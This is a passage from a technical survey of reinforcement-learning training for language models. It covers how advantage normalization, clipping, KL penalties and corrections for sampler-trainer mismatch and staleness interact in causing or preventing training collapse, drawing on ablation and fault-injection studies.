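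Liu, Liu and colleagues got their best results by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation. They attribute these results to smaller updates, but that explanation may not hold for very easy batches. If 95% of the batch's answers are right, the only wrong answer in a group of eight would get an advantage of −4.0 under this scheme, compared with −2.65 under GRPO.

Khatri and colleagues compared dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the batch's, and not dividing at all, and found that the three performed similarly. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) cites a study in which removing the division improved the calibration of the model's probabilities but slowed training. Whether the division hurts, helps or makes no difference seems to depend largely on how much the rewards vary.

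### Clipping and the fall in entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 0.69 nats, compared with 0.056 nats for two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Entropy collapse is a rapid fall in entropy early in training. It is different from a collapse in performance, but a policy that gives nearly the same answer every time has little to learn from.

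The DAPO team saw entropy collapse when they trained Qwen2.5-32B with ordinary PPO or GRPO, and they traced it to the upper clipping limit. With a limit of 1.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before it loses its gradient. A token at 0.9 never reaches the limit, because that would require a probability of 1.08. Likely tokens can therefore keep gaining probability while the limit holds back unlikely ones. Consistent with this explanation, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

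Raising the upper limit to 1.28 kept entropy higher. The team left the lower limit at 0.8, because loosening it would let training push unlikely tokens toward zero. They then reported accuracy on AIME 2024 as they added one change after another:

| Recipe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + exclude answers cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| + upper clipping limit of 1.28 | 38% |
| + gradual penalty for very long answers | 41% |
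| + equal weight for every token | 42% |
| + replace groups in which all answers are right or all wrong | 50% |

In a cumulative table like this, the gain credited to each change depends on the order in which the changes were added. The last change, which affects normalization by removing groups with no advantage, added eight points on top of the looser clipping, and might have added more or less without it. The two-point gain from clipping equals less than one problem out of 30, although the team averaged the scores over 32 attempts at each problem.

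Liu, Liu and colleagues found that the same change helped only some models. In Qwen3 models that had already been trained further after pretraining, a higher limit slowed the fall in entropy and improved accuracy. In the base models, it barely changed entropy and sometimes reduced accuracy. Clipping affected only about 0.3% of the base models' tokens, so moving the limit could not change much directly. DAPO's policy was also a base model, but it was larger and was trained with sixteen gradient steps per batch, which gives ratios more time to drift.

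The limit also changes which tokens lose their gradient. At a limit of 1.2, clipping mostly affected tokens such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which often start a new line of reasoning. At 1.28, it affected fewer tokens, mainly common ones such as "is" and "the". The 4-billion-parameter model kept improving as the limit rose to 1.32, the highest value tested, while the 8-billion-parameter model did best at 1.28.

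*Clipping Bottleneck* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, separates the decision to clip a token from the size of its update. The team multiplied probability ratios by random numbers between 0.8 and 1.2. Entropy collapsed when this noise affected the clipping decision, but training stayed stable when it affected only the size of the update. In the stable runs, AIME accuracy peaked at about 40%, compared with 37% for ordinary DAPO. The team repeated each experiment three times.

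The separation is imperfect. The team attributes the gain to tokens that were just outside the limits until the noise brought them back inside, so the second version must also have changed which tokens contributed. Still, the collapse in the first version suggests that errors in the ratio can make clipping cause instability instead of preventing it.

### One ratio for the whole answer

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that clipping single tokens is the wrong approach when the reward belongs to the whole answer. Their algorithm, GSPO, uses one ratio for all n tokens:

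s = (probability of the answer now / probability when generated)^(1/n)

The ratio for an answer is the geometric mean of its token ratios, so it stays very close to 1. The paper sets the limits at 0.9997 and 1.0004. In a 1,000-token answer, the ratio passes the upper limit if one token becomes 1.5 times as likely and nothing else changes. In a 10,000-token answer, that token would have to become 55 times as likely.

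"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" compares two algorithms, GRPO and GSPO, on a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. After one update, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same answer were different, and the ratios between new and old token probabilities fluctuated wildly. GRPO converged properly only when the program forced the new policy to reuse the old policy's experts. GSPO did not need this fix and learned faster, even though the share of tokens it clipped was about a hundred times as large. A high clipping rate therefore does not by itself indicate a problem, and clipping rates from different algorithms are not comparable.

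The team also reports that collapsed GRPO runs often could not be recovered, even by going back to an earlier checkpoint and retuning the clipping range. In those cases, the same condition caused both clipping and the usual remedy after stopping a run to fail.

*Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) points out a weakness of GSPO's averaging. If one token becomes five times as likely and another a fifth as likely, the changes cancel, and GSPO clips neither token. When an answer crosses the clipping limit, all its tokens lose their gradient, including those that hardly changed.

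*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compares GSPO with a version that keeps the clipping but does not weight the update by the ratio. The learning curves mostly overlapped, which suggests that GSPO works through clipping rather than reweighting. Neither version divided by the standard deviation, so the comparison does not show whether normalization would change the result.

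Khatri and colleagues had more trouble with GSPO. Its original limits worked poorly on their 8-billion-parameter model, so they had to widen the range about tenfold. Several runs then diverged partway through. Restarting from a good checkpoint worked for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for Llama-4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model.

### How normalization affects clipping and entropy

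Normalization sets the size of the advantage, which affects how quickly a token reaches the clipping limit. In a group of eight answers with one correct, dividing by the standard deviation raises the correct answer's advantage from 0.875 to 2.65.

Suppose the same phrase appears in many answers, and each gradient step raises a token's log-probability by 0.03 times the advantage. The 0.03 is invented, but the pattern does not depend on its exact value. The table shows the token's probability ratio at the end of a batch, with an upper limit of 1.2.

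| Gradient steps per batch | Advantage 2.65 | Advantage 0.875 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 1.27, past the limit at step 3 | 1.11 |
| 16 | 1.27, past the limit at step 3 | 1.20, past the limit at step 7 |

With one step per batch, clipping has no effect, so the update reflects the full difference in advantage. With sixteen steps, both tokens reach the clipping limit, and a threefold difference in advantage leads to probability increases of 27% and 20%. Clipping can therefore partly make up for normalization that produces very large advantages, but only when training takes enough steps per batch.

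The effect on entropy depends on which tokens reach the clipping limit. When the limit is 1.2, a token with a probability above 0.83 can never reach it, because its new probability would have to exceed 1. If clipping keeps a rare token's probability from growing by more than a factor of 1.2 per batch, the token needs 13 batches to rise from 0.01 to 0.1. With a limit of 1.28, it needs 10. Larger advantages bring rare tokens to the limit sooner, while common tokens continue to gain probability, so entropy should fall faster.

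Lower entropy in turn affects normalization. As answers to a question become more alike, more groups have identical rewards and contribute nothing, even if every answer is wrong. In the groups where rewards still differ, often only one answer's reward differs from the rest, and that answer gets the largest possible advantage. DAPO reports both nearly identical answers within groups and a growing share of questions that the policy always got right. Each safeguard could therefore make a fault in the other worse.

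The evidence for this chain is uneven. Normalization changes the advantage by simple arithmetic, and the DAPO experiments support the link from clipping to entropy, but none of these studies measured whether dividing by the standard deviation changes the share of clipped tokens. DAPO's optimizer, AdamW, also weakens the link from normalization to clipping. It divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so tripling every advantage would change little. Normalization matters mainly when it changes the balance between questions or when advantages suddenly grow.

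*Clipping Bottleneck* gives some indirect evidence. Replacing normalized advantages with raw rewards of 1 and −1 barely changed peak accuracy (38% instead of 37%) but delayed the peak from step 140 to step 280. The change also removed the subtraction of the group's mean, and that alone could explain the slower progress.

Entropy is also an imperfect guide to performance. Khatri and colleagues found nearly the same entropy at each step with batches of 768 and 2,048 answers, but the larger batches gave much better results on other tests.

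### Removing one component at a time

Khatri and colleagues ran the largest set of ablations, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics without a KL penalty, and fitted its pass rate R on 1,000 held-out problems to the compute used, C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling it approaches, C_mid is the compute at which it has made half its gain, and B measures how steeply it rises. Three repeated runs gave values of A within about 0.015 of each other, so the team treats differences in A below 0.02 as noise.

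Their final recipe, ScaleRL, normalizes over the batch and uses CISPO's cap on token weights instead of ordinary clipping. They then reversed one choice at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. All the versions had about the same ceiling, but going back from CISPO to DAPO's form of clipping reduced B from 2.01 to 1.77, so training was slower.

Some of these components had made a large difference to the simpler baseline, although most look dispensable from these results alone. For example, computing the model's last layer at higher precision, which reduces training-inference mismatch, raised the baseline's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, but removing this change from ScaleRL had almost no effect.

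These results come close to the four needed to calculate an interaction. With the precision fix as one component and the rest of ScaleRL as the other, the interaction is about

0.61 − 0.61 − 0.61 + 0.52 = −0.09

The negative value means the two overlap. CISPO may be responsible, because Khatri and colleagues found the precision fix most useful with GRPO- and DAPO-style clipping. However, ScaleRL differs from the baseline in several other ways, and the team estimated the baseline's ceiling from shorter runs. When they repeated the test on Llama-4 Scout, the fix helped again, even with the rest of ScaleRL in place.

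They conclude that a component can look redundant in one recipe and still be decisive in another. The clipping limit is another example. Changing the upper clipping limit changed the performance ceiling with DAPO's objective, while CISPO performed about the same with caps of 4, 5 and 8. A well-tuned DAPO run can match CISPO, but a poorly chosen limit hurts performance more with DAPO.

### Why a harmless removal proves little

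A safeguard makes a difference only in runs where the fault it guards against occurs. Suppose a fault occurs in 5% of runs and always causes a collapse if the safeguard is missing. One run without the safeguard will look fine 95% of the time, and three such runs will all look fine 86% of the time. An experimenter would need 59 runs without the safeguard to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse.

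Several of the null results above have this weakness. Dividing by the standard deviation made no difference on hard problems because the rewards never became nearly equal. Changing the clipping limit had little effect on base models whose tokens seldom reached it. ScaleRL also drops questions once the policy answers them correctly at least 90% of the time, which removes many of the groups where normalization is most likely to cause trouble.

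Short runs can hide faults too. The baseline of Khatri and colleagues became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. Training stayed stable for about 5,000 GPU-hours with DAPO's upper limit raised to 1.26, about 6,000 with the precision fix, and about 7,000 with CISPO. An ablation that ended at 3,000 GPU-hours would have found no difference in stability among these four setups. As training became unstable, the share of answers cut off at the length limit often grew. Once that share reached 10–15%, performance typically fell and did not recover without intervention.

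The case for dropping the KL penalty is even weaker, because none of these studies tested removing it. Successful runs without the penalty show that training can work without it, but not what would happen if another safeguard failed. Khatri and colleagues note that ProRL, an earlier project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps, relied on KL regularization among other measures to keep its long run stable.

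### The missing factorial experiment

None of the main studies ran a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of several components, on two or more of the four safeguards.

| Study | Normalization | Clipping | KL penalty | Two safeguards crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | changed together with length division | not varied | absent | no |
| *DAPO* | changed by replacing groups with equal rewards | upper limit raised | removed without a test | no, changes added in sequence |
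| Liu, Liu and colleagues | varied | upper limit varied | absent | no |
| Khatri and colleagues | varied | type and limits varied | absent | no |
| Zheng, Liu and colleagues | not varied | by token or by answer | not studied | no |
| *Clipping Bottleneck* | removed | decision and update size varied | absent | no |

Liu, Liu and colleagues came closest with Lite PPO, a simple recipe that outperformed both GRPO and DAPO on base models. It differs from DAPO in normalization and clipping, but also in how it handles long answers and groups with equal rewards. Without results for recipes that change only some of these features, we can't tell which difference mattered, or whether the differences mattered only in combination.

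No 2026 study on arXiv appears to vary clipping, the KL penalty and normalization in combination, although a limited search could have missed one. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) comes closest, but it combines changes to a learned reward model. It includes 21 runs that repeat this design but divide each advantage by the standard deviation of its group of eight. These runs test normalization in combination with changes in the reward, but not with another safeguard.

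The experiment would take a lot of compute but would be feasible. Switching each of the three safeguards on and off gives eight combinations, or 24 runs with three random seeds each. If each run took 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, as in Khatri and colleagues' first round of ablations, the whole experiment would take 84,000 to 96,000 GPU-hours, slightly less than the 100,000 they used for their longest single run. Such short individual runs could miss faults that develop later, so the experiment would reveal more if some of them included a known fault from the start.

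## Experiments that introduce one known fault

Some researchers add a known fault to training, or remove one, keep everything else the same, and see which safeguards still work. Ablation studies instead change a safeguard and wait for a fault to arise on its own. Adding or removing a known fault is the most direct test for a common cause, because the experimenter decides which runs contain the fault. If two safeguards work without the fault and fail with it, the experimenter doesn't have to infer the cause from a pattern of failures.

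A run that collapses with clipping on shows that clipping was not enough, but not whether it helped. To find that out, the experimenter also needs a run with the same fault and no clipping. Suppose accuracy is 60% without the fault and 10% with the fault and no clipping. Clipping protects against this fault if adding it raises accuracy from 10% to 50%, but not if accuracy stays at 10%.

Most of these experiments introduce training-inference mismatch, staleness or both. Either fault makes the sampler's probabilities differ from the trainer's, so it affects the safeguards through log-probabilities, the input that most safeguards share.

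### Where training-inference mismatch comes from

Developers usually generate answers with a program built for speed, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute updates with another, such as FSDP or Megatron. The two programs load the same weights but can give the same token different probabilities, because they add numbers in different orders and the computer rounds after each addition. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example from a 4-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2, because the format cannot store 2.5. Training mostly uses 16-bit numbers, which round much more finely, but the errors pass through every layer of the network. The order of additions can also depend on how many requests a program handles at once, so even a single program can give the same token two different probabilities.

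Quantization, which stores the sampler's numbers at lower precision to save time and memory, widens the gap. A mixture-of-experts design also widens it, because a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different expert. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two programs on about 12 million tokens from each of two models, a mixture-of-experts model and an ordinary one. The gap in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), exceeded 1 for 1.13% of tokens in the mixture-of-experts model and 0.028% in the ordinary model. The largest gaps were 19.4 and 2.1, respectively.

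Some mismatches are configuration errors, which developers can correct directly. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) mentions samplers that report probabilities from a different distribution than the one they sampled the token from, and text that becomes different tokens when the trainer tokenizes it again. Rounding differences are harder to remove because doing so requires special software that performs every addition in a fixed order, which slows generation.

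Staleness arises when the sampler keeps using older weights while the trainer updates the policy. Many systems allow this because some answers take far longer to generate than others. The resulting gap grows with every update until the sampler receives new weights, whereas a rounding gap exists even before the first update.

### One token with two probabilities

Suppose the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.10 and the trainer's log-probability is higher by 1. The trainer's probability is then 0.27, and the true ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's is e, or about 2.7. If the trainer's log-probability is lower by 1, its probability is 0.037 and the ratio is 0.37. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports gaps near 1 for a few extreme tokens in an ordinary run, although the average gap in each batch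 is small.

As in the earlier example with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.08, the gap between the sampler and the trainer can trigger clipping only if p_old comes from the sampler. With recomputation, the trainer supplies p_old, so the ratio starts at 0.27 / 0.27 = 1 and clipping is not triggered. The token should count 2.7 times as much as it does, because the sampler draws it 10% of the time and the trainer's policy would draw it 27% of the time.

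With bypass, the sampler supplies p_old, so the ratio starts at 2.7. A token with a positive advantage then gets no gradient, and one with a negative advantage gets 2.7 times the normal gradient. If the ratio starts at 0.37 instead, a token with a positive advantage gets 37% of the normal gradient, and one with a negative advantage gets none. Clipping is now active, but rounding error causes it to drop some tokens and reweight others.

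The KL penalty misses the gap for much the same reason as recomputation does. Programs typically compute both the policy's and the reference model's probabilities in the trainer, so the formula does not use the sampler's probability for the token.

### Training with and without the mismatch

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* isolates the effect of mismatch using a sampler called VeXact, whose log-probabilities match the trainer's to the last bit. VeXact runs the same model code as the trainer and adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The paper compares models trained with VeXact and with vLLM, using the same algorithm, data and settings.

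The first comparison used REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, with one update per batch, advantages normalized over the batch, and no clipping. With vLLM, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model improved until about step 280, after which its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the same model kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.534. A dense 1.7-billion-parameter model was also much less stable with vLLM than with VeXact.

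The second comparison used GRPO on the smaller model. Each batch supplied four gradient steps, so clipping could act from the second step on.

| Sampler and source of p_old | Training reward |
|---|---|
| VeXact | stayed around 0.93 |
| vLLM, recomputation | fell from 0.87 to 0.40 by step 650, partly recovered, then fell to nearly zero after step 1,665 |
| vLLM, bypass | fell to about 0.4 and stayed above zero |

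The runs without mismatch were also more stable with two other random seeds, a second dataset and a Llama model. Only the sampler differed, so mismatch must have caused the decline. Normalization and clipping together did not prevent it. The team did not run GRPO with mismatch but without clipping, so clipping may still have slowed the decline. The published settings list no KL penalty.

The KL estimates were no better as a warning. The team used k1 and k3 to estimate the KL divergence between the current policy and the previous one, which some programs use to stop an update early. With recomputation, both estimates stayed nearly flat for about 700 steps while the reward fell by more than half, so a limit on this divergence would not have triggered. With bypass, both estimates rose noticeably, so the choice of p_old can determine whether a KL monitor detects the fault. Neither estimate measures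 divergence from the frozen reference model, and that divergence might have behaved differently.

Damage was visible much sooner in individual updates. During the first ten steps of a run on grade-school mathematics, the team checked whether each update moved token probabilities in the intended direction. For 17.3% of tokens, the update made a token with a positive advantage less likely or one with a negative advantage more likely. With VeXact, every token's probability moved in the intended direction.

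### Drift and signal

Marek and Ryabinin explain how small differences in probability can add up to a collapse. Take one position in an answer, where the trainer gives the next token the distribution p and the sampler gives it q. Let s = ∇log p be the token's score, the direction that makes the token more likely, and let R be the reward. The token comes from q, so the expected update at this position is the average of R × s under q. An average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance:

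E_q[R s] = E_q[R] × E_q[s] + Cov_q(R, s)

Marek and Ryabinin call the first term drift and the second signal. Only the signal depends on which tokens led to which rewards. When p = q, the drift is zero, because

E_p[s] = Σ p × ∇log p = Σ ∇p = ∇(Σ p) = ∇1 = 0

When p and q differ, the average score is generally not zero. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the trainer gives each a probability of 0.5 while the sampler gives them 0.6 and 0.4. For the number that controls the first token's probability (its logit), the scores are 0.5 and −0.5, and their average under the sampler is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. If every answer earns a reward of 1, there is nothing to learn, but the update still makes the first token more likely, which moves the trainer's probabilities toward the sampler's.

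The sampler is a copy of the trainer with an error added, so it moves whenever the trainer does. If quantization always favours the first token, the trainer moves toward 0.6, the sampler receives the new weights and moves further, and the trainer moves toward it again. Imitating a fixed model is harmless because the drift stops once the two agree. This explains why a model can learn from text written by an entirely different model but collapse because of rounding errors when generating its own.

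#### Why group centering leaves drift behind

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, but this need not remove the first term. It makes the average advantage zero over all answers to a question, but not at each position within them. Suppose half the answers have an opening that leads to a correct result 90% of the time, and the other half have one that does so 10% of the time. With rewards of 1 and 0, the average advantage is +0.4 after the good opening and −0.4 after the bad one. If the sampler's average score is 0.1 in both places, the drift is +0.04 after the good opening and −0.04 after the bad one, so the trainer moves toward the sampler in the first case and away from it in the second. These updates affect different choices, so they need not cancel.

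Dividing by the standard deviation, which is 0.5 here, doubles both the drift and the signal. Normalization therefore reduces the drift by centering the rewards, then rescales what remains. This account is consistent with one of Marek and Ryabinin's tests with mismatch, in which training was most stable with group-centered rewards and least stable with uncentered rewards of 1 and 0.

#### Two ways to remove it

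Importance sampling multiplies each token's update by p / q. In the two-token example, the weights are 0.83 and 1.25, and the weighted scores average zero. This ratio can be very large for rare tokens and make the update very noisy, so most programs cap it, often at 2. Capping the ratio, which is called truncated importance sampling, allows some of the drift to return.

Score centering, which Marek and Ryabinin introduced, subtracts the average score instead. The scores 0.5 and −0.5 become 0.4 and −0.6, which average zero under the sampler without any ratio. Computing the average exactly would require the sampler's probability for every token in the vocabulary, but in their tests, using only the sampler's 128 most likely tokens worked as well and added less than 1% to training time.

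### The same safeguard under different faults

Marek and Ryabinin compared these corrections with the clipping rules of PPO and DAPO on Countdown, where a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model with one of three sampler faults: fixed random noise in the sampler's weights, an 8-bit sampler, or a sampler that received new weights only every 64 steps. All runs subtracted the group's mean reward and took one gradient step per batch. The ratios used the sampler's recorded probabilities, so clipping could apply even on that step.

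Runs with PPO or DAPO clipping withstood staleness but collapsed under quantization and weight noise. Marek and Ryabinin reason that the clipping range suits ratios that arise when the policy moves, as happens with staleness but not with numerical error. Runs with truncated importance sampling remained stable at the lowest of three noise levels, but collapsed at about step 180 at the middle level and step 40 at the highest. Only runs with score centering remained stable at the highest level.

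They also trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics with increasingly coarse samplers. The samplers differed partly in the precision of the cache that stores intermediate results for reuse.

| Sampler | No correction | Truncated importance sampling | Score centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit floating point | stable, 58% training accuracy | stable | stable |
| with a 4-bit cache | collapsed within 200 steps | 51% | 52% |
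| 8-bit integers, 4-bit integer cache | below 5% | 12% | 30% |

The mildest setting did no visible harm within 800 steps. Marek and Ryabinin deliberately made the faults severe because they struggled to find natural mismatch strong enough to distinguish the best methods in short runs. They treat these results as a stand-in for long runs with milder mismatch. This is plausible if drift accumulates, but it is still an extrapolation. Developers disagree in their reports about how much harm mild mismatch does.

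They also tested the methods mostly one at a time. "PPO" and "DAPO" here mean only the clipping rules, without a KL penalty, early stopping or the rest of each recipe. The experiment shows that group centering and clipping are both vulnerable to numerical mismatch, but not that a full set of safeguards would fail.

#### When clipping fails under staleness too

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on Countdown and got a different result for PPO. This table gives the accuracy of the 0.6-billion-parameter model after 40 steps. Accuracy rose from 8.2% to 46.5% when no fault was introduced.

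| Method | Quantized sampler | Stale sampler | Both faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 26.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| PPO clipping | 26.2% | 0.0% | not run |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% | 27.1% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% | 18.4% |
| Both corrections | 46.0% | 32.0% | 30.5% |

PPO now failed under staleness because Li and colleagues computed p_old from the trainer's weights just before each batch. The ratio therefore started at 1 no matter how old the sampler's weights were. Clipping limited only the policy change over the four gradient steps within a batch, not the much larger difference between the trainer and the sampler.

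Li and colleagues also ran PPO without clipping. They measured each policy's final distance from one trained without the fault, taking the distance between two fault-free runs as 1. With a quantized sampler, the distance was 336 without clipping and 14 with it. A single uncorrected update per batch gave 13, so clipping offset the effect of the extra gradient steps but not that of quantization. With a stale sampler, the distance was 534 without clipping and 699 with it. Their method, which clips against the sampler's weights and adds score centering, stayed at 1.9.

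Clipping can protect against staleness if the ratio compares the current policy with the weights that generated the answers. If the ratio uses more recent weights instead, clipping does not provide this protection, even though the code runs as written.

#### Staleness and the learning rate

Clipping does not always prevent collapse, even when its ratio compares the trainer with the weights that generated the answers. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used this ratio in ordinary GRPO with group normalization, and varied the learning rate and how often the sampler received new weights. Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters still collapsed when the sampler's weights were too old for the learning rate.

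For training to remain stable, the number of steps between sampler updates multiplied by the learning rate had to stay below a roughly constant limit. In an example with invented rates, if a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ is just stable with an update every 8 steps, an update every 16 steps requires a rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁶. This rule may partly explain why PPO still worked with 64 steps of staleness in Marek and Ryabinin's experiment, but the learning rates are not comparable because they used a different optimizer.

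Among the runs that collapsed, halving the learning rate roughly doubled the time until the collapse. A run with a lower rate can therefore look stable only because it ends before it would have collapsed. The reward may rise until the collapse, so a developer watching it would have no reason to stop the run. Song and colleagues analysed the update and found that group normalization can reinforce the policy's recent movement, while other parts of GRPO can oppose it. The formula alone does not determine which effect is stronger.

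### Which safeguards these runs tested

| Experiment | Fault | Normalization | Clipping | KL penalty toward the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeXact with REINFORCE | numerical mismatch | by batch | absent | none listed |
| VeXact with GRPO | numerical mismatch | by group | yes, four steps per batch | none listed |
| Marek and Ryabinin | weight noise, quantization, staleness | group mean only | in the PPO and DAPO runs | absent |
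| Li and colleagues | quantization, staleness, both | group mean only | in the PPO runs and their own method | none listed |
| Song and colleagues | staleness | by group | yes | in the formula |

The safeguards' inputs suggested that wrong log-probabilities would disturb clipping and the KL penalty, but that a held-out score would still work as a safeguard. The results for clipping and the held-out score agree with this. In the VeXact comparison, the held-out AIME score fell along with the reward, and that drop would have given a developer a reason to stop.

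The prediction about the KL penalty remains almost untested. Song and colleagues include the penalty in their objective, but its strength can be zero, and they do not compare runs with and without it. The penalty might help even though it cannot measure the mismatch, because drift builds up over many steps and the penalty limits the total distance from the reference model. Testing this would require training with and without mismatch, and with and without the penalty, while keeping normalization and clipping on.

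### Corrections that cover different errors

Several experiments combine corrections, which gives better evidence about layered safeguards than testing each correction alone. In the VeXact comparison, the best repair for vLLM capped the weight of each token and also discarded whole answers whose total mismatch was too large. This combination nearly matched the fault-free run and did better than discarding answers alone.

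These measures catch different errors. If every token in a 1,000-token answer has a log-probability that is off by 0.01 in the same direction, each token's ratio stays well below a cap of 2, but the ratio for the whole answer is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A single token with a ratio of 5 can distort an update even if the rest of the answer is exact. The rule for discarding answers worked better when it used only the mismatch between the two programs under the same weights. A ratio that includes the policy's own movement partly repeats what clipping already does.

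Score centering and importance sampling also complement each other, but how much depends on the fault. In Li and colleagues' accuracy figures, the interaction under staleness is 32.0 − 20.9 − 12.2 + 0.2 = −0.9, so the gains nearly add up. Under quantization it is 46.0 − 43.2 − 46.5 + 26.4 = −17.3, so the gains overlap heavily, because either correction alone brings accuracy close to the fault-free level. Score centering removes the drift but still measures the signal on the sampler's choices. This does little harm when the sampler differs from the model being trained only by rounding error, but more when the sampler is many updates behind.

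#### A collapse on text that the sampler never wrote

Li and colleagues' own method has three parts. Score centering handles the numerical mismatch, clipping against the sampler's weights handles staleness, and the sampler gets new weights when the ratios become too uneven. The method measures unevenness by the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the average squared ratio, and updates the sampler when it falls below 0.5. The effective sample size is 1 when all ratios equal 1, and drops to 0.55 if 1% of tokens have a ratio of 10 and the rest about 0.91.

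On a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a stale sampler, the full method reached 51.9% accuracy, compared with 57.6% without staleness. When the researchers left out the sampler updates, two of three runs fell below the model's starting accuracy of 33.4% and produced very short answers. Yet the measured KL distance from fault-free training was as low as in a healthy run.

The KL measurement failed because the researchers computed it on text from the old sampler. In the collapsed runs, the policy had moved toward tokens that the starting model almost never chose, in contexts that the old sampler almost never reached. When the researchers examined the trainer's own answers, tokens with a starting probability below 0.001 accounted for about 90% of the divergence from the starting model, up from at most 14% before the collapse. Clipping, centering and the KL measurement all depended on the same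 stale text, a coupling factor that the researchers removed by generating new answers.

#### How a correction can do harm

Yu and colleagues propose calibrated importance sampling, which sets a different cap for each token. A gap of a given size in log-odds changes the ratio a lot for an unlikely token and hardly at all for a nearly certain one. With p as the trainer's probability and e^ε as the factor by which the odds differ, the ratio is

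p / q = p + (1 − p) × e^ε

They found that the spread of ε varies little with p, so they cap e^ε at 1 + λ for every token. This is the same as capping the ratio at 1 + λ(1 − p). With their λ of 2.3, the cap is 3.07 for a token with probability 0.1 and 1.02 for one with probability 0.99. A fixed cap of 2 would be too strict for the first token and too loose for the second.

They trained three mixture-of-experts models on grade-school mathematics, with clipping and no KL penalty, and tested each on five benchmarks. The smallest model averaged 28.9% before training. After training, it averaged 31.0% without a correction, 31.4% with a fixed cap and 34.8% with the calibrated cap. Over 87 steps, this natural level of mismatch made training less effective but did not cause a collapse.

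Poorly chosen corrections for the mismatch did far more damage than the mismatch itself. A fixed cap of 1.13, which affected about as many tokens as the calibrated cap, reduced the average to 8.9%. Adding a lower limit that raised small weights reduced it to 6.0%. Almost all the noise came from ratios above 1, so the lower limit removed little noise and introduced a new fault, bias.

#### Adding a KL term

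Score centering fails when the trainer moves too far from the sampler, the policy that generated the answers. *Regularized Score Centering* (Bai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a KL penalty on the distance between the two, which resets when the sampler gets new weights. The researchers turned off the usual KL penalty, which measures distance from a fixed reference model.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on six interactive tasks, including online shopping and survival games, with an 8-bit sampler that received new weights every 64 steps. They also trained a larger model to fix software, with continuous generation and two learning rates. All runs in this table use score centering. The last column gives the interaction between truncated importance sampling and the KL term.

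| Task | Centering only | With importance sampling | With KL term | With both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 41.4 | 52.2 | 60.5 | 74.8 | +4 |
| TextWorld | 99.1 | 92.1 | 95.3 | 100.0 | +12 |
| AppWorld | 12.3 | 12.3 | 11.1 | 14.0 | +3 |
| BabyAI | 0.8 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 18.1 | +11 |
| Crafter | 1.1 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 14.2 | +11 |
| Craftax | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 4.7 | +2 |
| Software, lower learning rate | 58.5 | 59.1 | 61.1 | 54.8 | −7 |
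| Software, higher learning rate | 21.1 | 36.0 | 47.9 | 54.5 | −8 |

The interaction is positive on all six interactive tasks, so each measure helped more when the other was present. On Crafter, neither did much alone, but together they raised the score more than tenfold. The individual figures are noisy, since the three WebShop runs that used only centering had a standard deviation of 36 points, but chance is a less likely explanation when the sign is the same on all six tasks. The interaction is negative on the software task. At the higher learning rate, the benefits of the two measures overlapped, but using both still worked best. At the lower rate, the combination was worse than centering alone. Each of these software results comes from a single run.

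Clipping also helped when combined with importance sampling. On all six interactive tasks, importance sampling with PPO-style clipping beat importance sampling with neither clipping nor a cap (9.3 to 1.0 on Crafter, for example). The importance weights corrected for the difference between sampler and trainer, so clipping served its intended purpose of limiting changes to the policy itself.

Staleness can also weaken early stopping. The training reward scores answers from the old sampler, so it measures an earlier policy. Bai and colleagues found that evaluating the current policy could reveal a decline that this reward did not show. A developer with a stale sampler therefore needs a held-out score for the trainer's latest weights.

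## Measurements taken inside collapsing runs

When a run collapses without a deliberately added fault, researchers have to infer what went wrong first from quantities logged during training. A safeguard that weakens before the policy gets worse may be part of the cause, while one that weakens afterwards is more likely a symptom. Timing alone can't show cause, because a third quantity may drive both changes. The most useful studies therefore also change one quantity and check whether the others change in response.

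### Clipping fails as features collapse

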